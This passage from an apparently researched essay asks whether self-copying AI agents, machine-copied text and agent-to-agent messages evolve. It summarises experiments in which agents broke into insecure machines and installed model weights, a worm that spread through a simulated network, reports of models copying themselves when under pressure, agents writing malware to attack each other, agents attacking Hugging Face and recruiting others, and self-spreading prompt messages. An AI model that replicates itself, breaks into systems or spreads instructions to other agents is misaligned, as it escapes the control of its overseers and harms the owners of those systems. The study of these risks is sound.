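Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined the steps in May 2026. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a second machine, which ran a deliberately insecure web application, and install a complete working agent there. They counted a run as a success if the model on the second machine answered requests.

| Model controlling the agent | Weights it installed | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
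|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |

The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Claude and GPT run on their companies' computers and could not copy their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. The rise from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart shows how fast the skill is improving, but it is not a rise in Claude's reproduction number, because a Claude agent that installs Qwen creates an agent with Qwen's abilities, not another Claude agent.

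Refusals also reduce how often a model copies itself. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, so only 7% of all its runs produced a copy. Other things being equal, a variant that refused less often would leave more copies.

The researchers then used successful copies to start further rounds against different machines. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of the second-round attempts and 6% of the third-round attempts that it did not refuse. At a 19% success rate, an agent needs more than five attempts on average to make one copy, and at 6% it needs more than 16. Whether R exceeds 1 therefore depends on how many targets an agent can try before someone stops it, which the experiment did not measure.

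In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. Each copy received the original instruction from its parent and started the next round itself. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the start. At the model's 33% success rate, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so this single chain shows that repeated copying is possible but is not a reliable measure of how often it would succeed.

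### The Toronto worm

A single chain of copies can show that copying works, but a population grows only if some agents make more than one copy. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released one agent into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and left it alone for seven days, repeating this for a total of 15 runs. On average, the agent and its descendants took control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five.

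Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor, the kind of chip that language models usually need. Copies of the worm on the other machines sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. The worm therefore combines the two kinds of agent. Some copies are meant to hold weights, and the rest depend on those copies, much as other agents depend on a company.

The researchers used a shared pool of processors for the worm's model so that they could run several networks at once. The main runs therefore did not test whether the worm could install its own model, but in a separate test it did so in 69% of 32 attempts. The worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over, using tools the researchers had written for packaging the agent and starting a copy. The newsletter Import AI (2026) multiplies the success rates for each stage to estimate that an attack has about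 a 37% chance of ending in a new copy.

Early growth is more informative about R than the average number of copies per agent. That average was 0.95 (20.4 copies from 21.4 agents, including the original), but it would be just below 1 for any outbreak that started with one agent and spread widely before it ended, because every agent except the original has exactly one parent. With a constant R above 1, the number of copies would have grown exponentially. Guan and colleagues describe growth that was linear at first and then slowed, so new copies did not appear any faster as the number of agents increased.

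### Small models on household devices

Graphics processors powerful enough for these agents are still uncommon outside data centres. On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study of whether agents could manage without them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware.
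- Fifteen Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, jointly ran a model called Gemma4-26B at 0.39 tokens per second. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
- GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread a smaller model across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four trials out of five and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 takes up over a terabyte, far too much for a TV box, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so none of the models small enough for the devices could spread reliably on their own.

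Speed is another obstacle. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 boxes would need 43 minutes to produce a thousand tokens, and an agent may need many thousands to finish a task. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that a worm on such hardware could take days to complete parts of the process. According to Digital Trends, Anthropic expects the first such populations to double in roughly a day. Both figures are projections, since nobody has observed such a population.

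Anthropic also projected that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to appear but called Anthropic's use of the term "somewhat of a misnomer" because the model is split between devices.

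His objection raises a problem with counting agents. If 15 boxes together run one model, each box is part of an agent, not a copy of one, and adding a sixteenth makes the agent larger. The agent would reproduce only if it gained enough new boxes to run a second model independently. The number of infected devices could therefore rise for a long time while the number of agents stayed at one.

### Weak networks and conspicuous files

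The networks in these experiments were much easier to attack than most real ones. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers largely agree. Each of Palisade's machines had one easy weakness and no defences, and the instruction named the target. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. Bailey said that the break-in step in Anthropic's simulated network was trivial.

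The measured success rates therefore can't be used to estimate R on the internet. If only one machine in 20 had a weakness the Toronto agent could exploit, and the agent chose targets at random, its 37% chance per attack would fall below 2%. It would then need more than 50 attempts on average to leave one copy, and someone might notice it at each attempt. Newer models may do better, so the results do not set an upper limit on R either.

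The other common objection is that a model's weights are too big to move unnoticed. A security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network". An agent would need to sustain at least 264 megabits per second to move 119 gigabytes in an hour, and that traffic would stand out in most offices.

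Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. Those places are also the ones with enough graphics processors to host a copy, which strengthens the reply. Air and colleagues add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. This comparison is weaker, because few of the intrusions behind that median can have involved moving so much data.

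The objection also has less force against agents that don't have to copy a model's weights to every machine. In the Toronto design only machines with graphics processors need the weights, and an agent that uses a company's model needs none. The objection does rule out, for now, a large model spreading unnoticed through ordinary homes and offices.

### What a copy inherits

These experiments show several ways that copies of an agent can differ, although none was designed to study evolution. Only some of these differences would pass to later copies.

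Accidental copying errors are more common in weights than in an ordinary worm because the file is so much larger. If the transfer software does not check the file, the error rate from the Globus data implies that roughly one in 11 copies of a 119-gigabyte file would contain an error, compared with one in 12.6 million copies of a 100-kilobyte program. But a single wrong bit among nearly a trillion would seldom noticeably change the model, so selection would have few differences to act on.

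Palisade's agents also gave each copy different start-up scripts, file locations and settings. These differences would disappear after one generation if the copy wrote new scripts instead of keeping its parent's. In some runs the agent downloaded the same model from the public website Hugging Face instead of copying its own weights, so its offspring would not have inherited any useful change in those weights.

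The Toronto worm planned a separate attack for each machine, so its behaviour could vary a great deal. This flexibility is not heredity, because a plan made for one machine need not be passed to the next copy. The agents did pass some information to their offspring, such as which targets remained. They also put the login details they found into a store that all the agents shared. Because every lineage could use these details at once, they helped the whole population but gave no lineage an advantage over the others.

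Changes to the harness are the best candidates for heritable variation. Guan and colleagues did not tell the worm to improve itself, but several times an agent rewrote its own code after failing to break in or copy itself. If that agent later copied the altered code to another machine, its offspring would inherit a change that no person had made.

Unlike copying errors or the random rearrangements that Schulte and colleagues made, such changes can be aimed at a particular fault, because a language model can read an error message and write a change meant to fix it. The model still makes many mistakes. Code that did not run correctly accounted for 66% of the Toronto agents' failed break-ins. But while a copying error that stops a worm from working ends that line of descent, an agent can try a script, see that it fails and write another before it makes any copies, so most harmful variants never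 reach the next generation.

Agents can also use borrowed material that has already worked elsewhere, as the hybrids of viruses and worms do. The Toronto researchers included three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the agent's model had been trained. The agent could look up published information about these weaknesses, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Bailey compares AI agents with Mirai, a botnet that took over cameras and routers in 2016. Mirai ran on several kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind of chip. An agent could do that itself, which would remove people from the fourth rung of the ladder (making the changes). Bailey doubts that Anthropic has demonstrated this convincingly, and he expects AI to change who does the work more than what botnets can do.

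People may not have to write the first self-copying program. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, had to translate the same system into different programming languages. Within four hours, their work began to conflict and they wrote self-copying programs to attack one another, though no one had asked them to. The programs were conventional malware, not copies of the agents.

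### Inherited notes: selection or learning

An agent can also change what it passes on by leaving notes, without changing its code. Digital Trends reports that Anthropic let copies of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier copies, and that their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The article compares this to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

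The notes provide heredity, since a later copy does better because of what an earlier one wrote. They also provide variation if different copies write different notes. Selection requires that some notes leave more descendants than others because of what they contain. Digital Trends does not say whether every copy passed on its notes or only the successful ones did, so its account does not establish whether selection occurred.

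Suppose half the copies in a generation have notes that give them a 35% chance of success, and half have notes that give them a 55% chance, for an average of 45%. If every copy passes its notes to one successor, both kinds remain equally common, so selection contributes nothing and any improvement must come from what the successors add to the notes. If only successful copies pass on their notes, 61% of the next generation will have the better kind, and the average will rise to 47.2%.

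That is a gain of about two points, but an increase from 45% to 84% over four steps requires nearly ten points per step. For selection alone to produce a first step that large, the two kinds of notes would have to give success rates of about 24% and 66%, and the gains would soon shrink as the better notes became more common. Most of the increase is therefore more likely to come from accumulated learning, with each copy adding to the notes it inherits. The experiment could test this by giving some copies notes from a randomly chosen predecessor, whether or not it had succeeded. If their success rate rose just as fast, selection would not be the cause.

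The notes are replicators in the sense used here if their content affects how often agents copy them. They would then fit Blackmore's description better than the agents do, because machines would write the information, copy it and determine which versions lasted. If every note passes to exactly one successor regardless of its content, the notes are a useful record but not replicators.

### A comparison of three ways to adapt

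Learning of this kind may be so fast that selection has little effect. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares learning and selection in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses one of two actions, and those who choose the wrong one for the current conditions leave no offspring. If the first action is right with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all made the same choice would die out the first time that choice was wrong.

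When a fraction f of the lineage chooses the first action instead, it loses growth in each generation. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret:

growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The environment then changes, so that p has a new value. A small share of the population, q₀, already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, and the rest still behave in the old way. The model compares three mechanisms:

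- **Darwinian:** inherited behaviour stays fixed, and the well-adapted lineage gradually outgrows the other.
- **Lamarckian:** in each generation the old lineage also closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- **Agent-directed:** the old lineage first produces n variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. It keeps the best variant and then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

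Natural selection operates in all three. The long-run rates at which growth regret shrinks are:

Darwinian: 2Δ

Lamarckian: −2 ln(1 − λ)

Agent-directed: −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ)

Δ is the initial growth advantage of the well-adapted lineage, and Gₙ(ρ) measures how much the best of n variants contributes on average.

For an example, let p change from 0.5 to 0.8, and let λ be 0.27. (In Anthropic's notes test the failure rate fell from 55% to 16%, which is about 27% of the remaining failures per generation, though the model's gap is not the same thing as a failure rate.) Let the agent try four variants per generation, each closing at most half the gap. Then the results are:

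| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations to cut the loss a hundredfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.39 | 12 |
| Lamarckian | 0.63 | 7 |
| Agent-directed | 1.67 | 3 |

The table understates how many generations the Darwinian mechanism needs, because it omits the time the well-adapted lineage takes to become common. If that lineage starts as one individual in a million, this adds about 72 generations in this example. The other mechanisms have no comparable delay, because the badly adapted lineage can improve without being replaced by a better one.

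In the example, however, the Lamarckian rate would be lower than the Darwinian one if λ were below about 0.17, because slow learning makes the two lineages more alike, which removes the difference selection acts on. Fast learning also removes this difference, but by then the population has nearly adapted. A population of agents could therefore improve rapidly with very little selection, so rapid improvement alone would be poor evidence that the agents were evolving in Darwin's sense.

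The model makes the agents' task easier than it would be in practice. Every variant moves in the right direction, and an external evaluator picks the one closest to the best behaviour. "Agent-directed" therefore means only that the agent decides how many variants to try. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evaluator is a set of tests that people chose. The Darwinian case is also limited, because the model has no mutation and selection can spread only behaviour that already exists.

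Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. The agent's scores then improve, but trying more variants only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population because it depends on actual reproduction, though this may be slow.

### Lineages too short for selection

The Palisade and Toronto researchers gave their agents the goal of spreading. An instruction that passes from parent to copy is part of the ancestor, like the copying routine that Ray wrote for Tierra, so it does not disqualify the results. Agents have sometimes tried to copy themselves without such an instruction. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to do so when they had access to a cluster of machines and their work came under pressure. They also note that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts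 in its evaluations.

The Toronto network comes closest to the ecosystem scenario of Müller and colleagues. Nobody chose which copies would reproduce, and some agents changed their own code. But no experiment has yet shown that, when people don't decide what counts as success, inherited differences between agents affect which lineages survive over many generations.

Such an effect would be hard to see in populations this small. Suppose half of 20 agents had a variant with an R of 1.2 and the other half had one with 1.1, as in the earlier example. Selection would shift the shares by about two percentage points in a generation, while chance would typically shift them by about 11. The lineages are also very short compared with the 31,500 generations of the *E. coli* experiment. That many generations would take about 118 years at the Toronto worm's average pace and a little over three years at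 the pace of Palisade's three-step chain. Agents that write their own improvements might need far fewer generations, but nobody has run a population long enough to find out.

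## Text and other data copied by machines

A message can spread more easily than an AI agent because other machines only have to pass it on, whereas an agent has to break into a machine and find a graphics processor there. A text, an image or a habit of a language model could be a replicator if its content affects how often machines copy it. Computers copy data constantly, but it is harder to establish whether changes pass from one copy to the next and whether people still decide which versions last.

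### Digital information as a replicator

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp argued in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016) that digital information already evolves, because some of it gets copied more than the rest. They estimated that the amount in storage had doubled about every 2.5 years for three decades. By 2014 it had reached 5 × 10²¹ bytes, roughly 500 times the space needed to store the genomes of everyone alive.

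An archive can grow for years without selection among its files, so quantity alone is not evidence of evolution. The evidence offered for selection is that some items multiply and others do not. People were sending about 500 million tweets a day, and other users passed some of them on, while many stayed as single copies. Every download of a video or an email also adds a copy.

In these examples people do the selecting, because they decide what to share and watch. Most of the copies are also never copied themselves. If a million people play a video from the same server, their devices make a million temporary copies of one file, and an error in one of them disappears when the viewer closes the page. A lineage needs copies of copies, but a file can have an enormous number of downloads while the R of each downloaded copy is close to zero. Computer viruses are a better example because their copies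 make further copies, and Gillings and colleagues describe the contest between viruses and antivirus software as mostly automated.

They also call digital selection "more Lamarckian than neo-Darwinian". Most of the 750 million edits to Wikipedia, for instance, were deliberate rather than random. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) treats the inheritance of acquired traits as a reason to deny that culture evolves by natural selection. Darwin's theory explains how a population can change without individuals passing on traits they acquire during life, whereas every cultural trait is acquired. Under the looser conditions used here, a text that people or machines rewrite can still evolve, but selection may explain little of its improvement. This was probably true of the notes that Anthropic's agents inherited.

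### Machine culture

In 2023 Brinkmann and colleagues proposed the idea of "machine culture". *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises it as machines that "generate, transmit, and select cultural variants", which correspond to variation, copying and selection. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives recommendation software as an example, because it changes who learns from whom and can keep reinforcing the same cultural traits. People also select among the algorithms, and the ones they prefer go on to influence people.

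Machine culture is a broader idea than Blackmore's third replicator, since machines must take part but people may too. *Technohybridism* describes a case of language change in which machines supply new variants while people and institutions choose among them.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a laboratory version. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines, which could practise on 1,000 puzzle networks in the time people needed for six. The machines contributed variation, but later generations consisted entirely of people, who did the selection and copying. Any machine-discovered strategy still in use at the end must therefore have passed from person to person.

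*Cognition spaces* (2026) models memes in a single population of people and AI systems, and assigns each meme a fitness and a rate at which it mutates into other memes. The same equations would apply whether people did all of the selecting or none, so a formal model like this one cannot show how much people contribute.

Copies are also hard to identify because texts can be alike without one being copied from another. *Technohybridism* cites the anthropologist Dan Sperber's idea that stories have "attractors", so versions of a story can grow alike because everyone who retells it distorts it in the same direction. Language models trained on similar data are especially likely to do this, and two of them may end their essays with the same sentence even if neither copied the other.

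*Light Will be Thrown* (2016) compares shared cultural traits to the shared body parts from which biologists infer common ancestry. The inference works best for traits that are unlikely to arise twice independently. A meaningless technical term ought to be an ideal marker of common ancestry, because nobody has a reason to invent it.

### A nonsense phrase in the training data

One such term is "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s. When someone digitised them, the software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

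To find out which language models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, produced it too. A comparison of what is known about the models' training data suggested that GPT-3 had learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

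The phrase could in principle go round in a loop, from web pages to a model and from the model's output to new web pages:

| Step | What does the copying | Source of changes | What decides which text survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Authors and publishers | Translation mistakes, or a model's choice of words | Authors, reviewers and editors |
| Collection | A web crawler | Errors in extracting the text | Rules that people wrote |
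| Filtering | Software | Deletions | Rules that people wrote |
| Training | Training software | Blending of many texts | Developers, who choose the data and the model they release |
| Use | The model | Random choices among likely words | The person who keeps or discards the answer |

Nobody has to see the text during collection and filtering, so a human-written rule can be the only check on whether the phrase reaches the next model. People make choices at every other stage, but they don't have to choose the phrase itself. Reviewers can accept a paper because its results look interesting, for example, and the phrase is passed on with it.

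There is good evidence that the phrase passed from the web into models, but weaker evidence that it passed from models back into papers. Its use increased in the 2020s, as one would expect if authors were using language models. But Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that most of the papers had authors from Iran, so the same translation mistake may have happened again. It also reports that a chemist had flagged the phrase by November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tools based on GPT-3 already existed, but far fewer people used them.

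The phrase's presence in later models also does not show that it passed from one model's output into another's training data. GPT-4o could have learned it from the same old web pages as GPT-3, rather than from text that GPT-3 generated.

Old pages can keep a phrase in circulation even if it cannot sustain itself. Suppose 20 permanent web pages contain the phrase, and each page in the training data leads the next model to put it into an average of 0.5 new pages, which stay online for one round of training. The first model adds 10 of these temporary pages, the second adds 15, and the number added per round approaches 20. The total levels off at about 40, although R is 0.5. If someone deleted the 20 permanent pages, the number of temporary pages would halve every round and soon fall to zero. A steady or rising count therefore does not show that R has reached 1.

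The case also provides little evidence of selection. Nobody has reported an altered version of the phrase that later copies inherited and that spread faster than the original. Some publishers retracted papers, while Elsevier defended the wording before issuing a correction. Screening software now flags the phrase, which should reduce its spread. Articles warning about the phrase add to the number of copies, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every page containing it would delete those articles too.

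Filters of this kind can favour new variants. Snoswell and colleagues mention "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which writers use to get past software that checks papers for misconduct. The software does part of the selecting, but people produce the variants deliberately.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, the researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune (further train) a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes acquires the obsession. It names the cat as its favourite animal and may begin an answer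 with "Purrfect!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the trait cannot pass between just any two AI systems.

The 2026 paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, the effect may not occur when a company trains all of a model's weights, as it does when building a model from scratch. The paper's evidence comes from open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its own.

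A student model can inherit a trait from numbers that a teacher model wrote, but this heredity is unreliable and people arrange all of it. They choose the trait, have the teacher write the numbers and train the student. A filter would not help, because the numbers don't mention the trait. If the trait concerned cats, a rule that deleted every mention of cats would let all the numbers through.

A trait that students only sometimes inherit can die out quickly. If each student had a 60% chance of inheriting it and each model taught one student, R would be 0.6, and only about 8% of lineages would still have the trait after five generations. If each model taught two students, R would be 1.2 and the trait could spread. Developers determine how many students each model teaches.

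Selection would require the trait to affect how many students a model teaches. A liking for cats probably doesn't, but it could spread alongside a trait that does, like the harmless file name in the earlier three-attempt program. If developers always used their most capable model as the teacher, and that model happened to like cats, its successors might like cats too. Since the training would take place anyway, the spread of the trait would not show up as additional electricity use.

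*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites a version that works in conversation. Weckbecker and colleagues shifted agents' animal preferences through harmless-looking discussions that contained specially selected words or word fragments. People chose what to transmit in this case too.

### Whether posts on Moltbook formed lineages

Information can also spread through messages between AI agents, with less human involvement. Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed 90,704 agents active there between 28 January and 20 February 2026 and identified 10,323 "cascades" of spreading information.

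A cascade was any set of posts by at least two agents that shared a phrase of two to five words, and the earliest post counted as the source. Later uses of a phrase were therefore assumed to descend from the first. But two agents can both write "context window" without either having read the other's post, since they may run on the same model. The count came to 8.6 million adoptions, or about 95 per agent, which suggests that many of the phrases were ordinary.

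If agents were picking up phrases from one another, greater exposure to a phrase should make an agent more likely to use it. In one of Yee and Koh's two statistical models, the chance of adoption does rise with exposure, though by less each time. In the other, each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Even a consistent pattern would be hard to interpret, because observing a social network cannot normally separate contagion from the tendency of similar members to connect, according to a general finding cited in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another study of Moltbook.

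Exact duplicates are better evidence of copying. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 51.2% of comments on Moltbook were exact duplicates of templates and that one comment appeared 10,637 times. But exact duplicates contain no variation. And if a program posts the same template thousands of times, the copies all come directly from the template rather than from one another, so they don't form a lineage.

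People were also involved. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that human operators triggered much of the posting. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key, a password that programs use, could post as any agent. Several of the screenshots that made the site famous came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

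Agents can vote for one another's posts, so votes could in principle act as a form of selection, but findings conflict on whether votes affect what agents write. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concludes that agents ignored this feedback and that what they wrote depended on their underlying model or first instructions. *The Moltbook Files* cites research in which agents did move towards content that had won votes. That could be learning rather than selection, because an agent can change its style after a successful post without producing copies or variants of that post.

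Papadopoulos and colleagues looked directly for messages containing requests to pass them on. They started with 1.4 million posts, removed a large spam campaign, and used keywords and a language model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. They then searched the site for other posts that shared links or ten-word sequences with these, or had a similar meaning.

In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. The most prominent message was a request for agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the request. Seven accounts, apparently under one person's control, produced most of the copies. A few other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The copies had led to hardly any further copies, so R was well below 1.

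A mock religion called Crustafarianism did slightly better, and some activity continued after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, so human operators may have helped it spread. Fewer than ten posts containing its installation instructions came from other agents.

### Messages that changed as they spread

In the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues got messages to pass through many agents. In each round, they had an agent carrying the message talk with a new agent. They then cleared both agents' memory of the conversation, so the new agent kept the message only if it had saved it in a file. A language model checked whether the file was likely to make the new agent pass the message on. Agents that passed this check became the carriers for the next round.

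Attempts to pass the message on succeeded 55% of the time when the agent had saved it in the file of standing instructions it reads whenever it starts, but only 17% of the time when it was in another file. At those rates, a carrier would have to meet about two new agents in the first case, or six in the second, for R to exceed 1.

Some messages changed a great deal within ten rounds but still spread just as well. One began by promoting American dominance and ended as a remark about the agents' hardware and operating system. Agents retold the messages in their own words and tended to make them more acceptable to other agents. This looks like an example of Sperber's attractors, since the retelling itself shifted the messages in a particular direction. Other messages included a request to be copied exactly, which kept their content stable.

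The researchers then followed four of the exact-copying messages for 20 rounds of 20 meetings each. All four survived, though agents still altered them occasionally and later copies inherited some of the alterations. Altered versions of two messages mostly died out, while changes accumulated in the other two. When the researchers tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, some spread better than the original.

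This experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions with text. During the 20 rounds, agents made the copies and the changes, and a version lasted only if other agents accepted it and passed it on. But people had bred the starting messages for their ability to spread, using a language model to propose changes. They also arranged the agents' meetings, deleted the agents' other files and wrote the criteria for the check between rounds. The check tested little more than whether a copy could reproduce, so it interfered less than a test for some useful ability would have.

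The test needs to be repeated before anyone can be sure how large the improvement is. With 50 meetings, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the best of several versions would tend to look better than the original even if all of them were equally good.

The messages were also fragile. A short warning about self-spreading messages in an agent's instructions stopped almost all transmission. The researchers tried to breed messages that could overcome it, but none of more than 150 got past the first new agent. The researchers had no more success on a private imitation of Moltbook, where agents were more suspicious and their reposts diluted the message. Only a hybrid had moderate success there. Its message persuaded agents to run a script that overwrote their instructions, so ordinary software did part of the copying.

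Agents have also passed on messages that nobody had selected for their ability to spread. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) discusses the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a security evaluation. The agents improvised a message board, where they shared discoveries and login details and passed information and goals to agents in separate evaluation runs. One later agent adopted its predecessors' interpretation of the situation and reasoned that it should recruit others. *Interactive Alignment* calls this clear evidence of cultural transmission, which makes the incident a strong case for copying without human involvement. To show selection as well, someone would have to compare rival messages on the board and find that some reached more agents because of their content.

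## What energy and computing use could reveal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages on a board that people could read afterwards. Blackmore's "dark information", by contrast, would be known only by its resource trace, meaning the measurable electricity, processor time, storage and network traffic it uses. The name is presumably an analogy with dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but infer from its gravity.

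The comparison is only partly right, because people can read computer memory. Someone who suspects a worm can inspect the files on a disk, and the researchers who searched Moltbook for self-spreading messages read its posts. But with a resource trace, nobody has to guess in advance what the information looks like. An electricity meter registers the power a program uses even if nobody has thought to look for that program.

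Blackmore also expected the process to "demand enormous resources for its expansion". She thought people would probably be unable to refuse it those resources without giving up the communication technologies they love. If it does need that much, its energy and computing use should eventually be easy to notice, but it could do a lot of copying before then.

### The least heat that copying can produce

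Physics sets a minimum cost for some operations on information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing a bit means forcing it into a fixed state, such as 0, whatever its state was before. This reduces two possible states to one, so the bit loses entropy (roughly, disorder), and it must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the minimum heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

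Such a small amount of heat is very hard to measure, and physicists took half a century to confirm the bound, in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). According to Physics World, they used a tiny silica bead instead of a silicon circuit.

Landauer's bound covers erasure and not copying as such. But a new copy usually goes into memory that already holds something else, and overwriting the old contents erases them. An AI model with 9 billion parameters, at 4 bits per weight, takes up 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4.5 gigabytes. The minimum heat for erasing that many bits is:

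3.6 × 10¹⁰ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ joules

A 10-watt device uses this much energy in a hundredth of a billionth of a second, so no electricity meter could detect it.

Resetting a modern silicon device takes more than 1,000 times Landauer's minimum energy, according to Physics World. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes the excess in ordinary chips largely to the capacitors that hold the bits, which give off heat when they discharge. But even if each bit took a billion times the minimum, erasing enough memory to hold the whole model would take a tenth of a joule, which the 10-watt device uses in a hundredth of a second.

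Landauer's bound also says nothing about how fast a replicator multiplies or how long it lasts. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a preprint of a paper he published the next year, tried to bring both into the calculation. He asked how likely copying would be to run backwards. When a bacterium divides, one cell and some food become two cells. The new cell could in principle fall apart into exactly the food it came from, though the chance is absurdly small. The second law of thermodynamics connects that chance to heat:

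Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/P)

Q is the average heat released, ΔS is the change in the entropy of the cells and their food, and P is the probability that the copying reverses itself in the time a division takes. The less reversible the copying is, the more entropy it must produce.

For the bacterium *E. coli*, England estimated P from the peptide bonds that hold its proteins together. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would take around 600 years to break on its own. If the cell divides every 20 minutes, irreversibility alone requires about 75 kT of heat per bond. The measured heat is 220 kT per bond, less than three times that minimum. MIT News reports a factor of about six for the published version. The bacterium releases about 1.5 billionths of a joule per division, around 15 times the Landauer minimum for the AI model.

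The published paper expresses the result as a general rule:

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs is the total entropy produced when one replicator makes one copy, in units of k, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one reverts to its exact ingredients. By this rule, a more durable replicator must produce more entropy to copy itself at the same rate. England calculated that a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. The same reaction with DNA, which lasts far longer, would have to release at least 16, so DNA could not copy itself that way at that speed.

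Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the usual interpretation of the rule cannot be right. For a population of n replicators, the rule gains an extra term, ln n, which grows without limit, so no replicator that produces a finite amount of entropy per copy could satisfy it at every population size. Kolchinsky offers two ways to resolve this. If replicators revert by the exact reverse of copying, the rate of reversion rises with at least the square of their number, and no fixed δ exists. If they break down into something other than their ingredients, breakdown is a separate process, and its rate sets no universal limit on the heat of copying.

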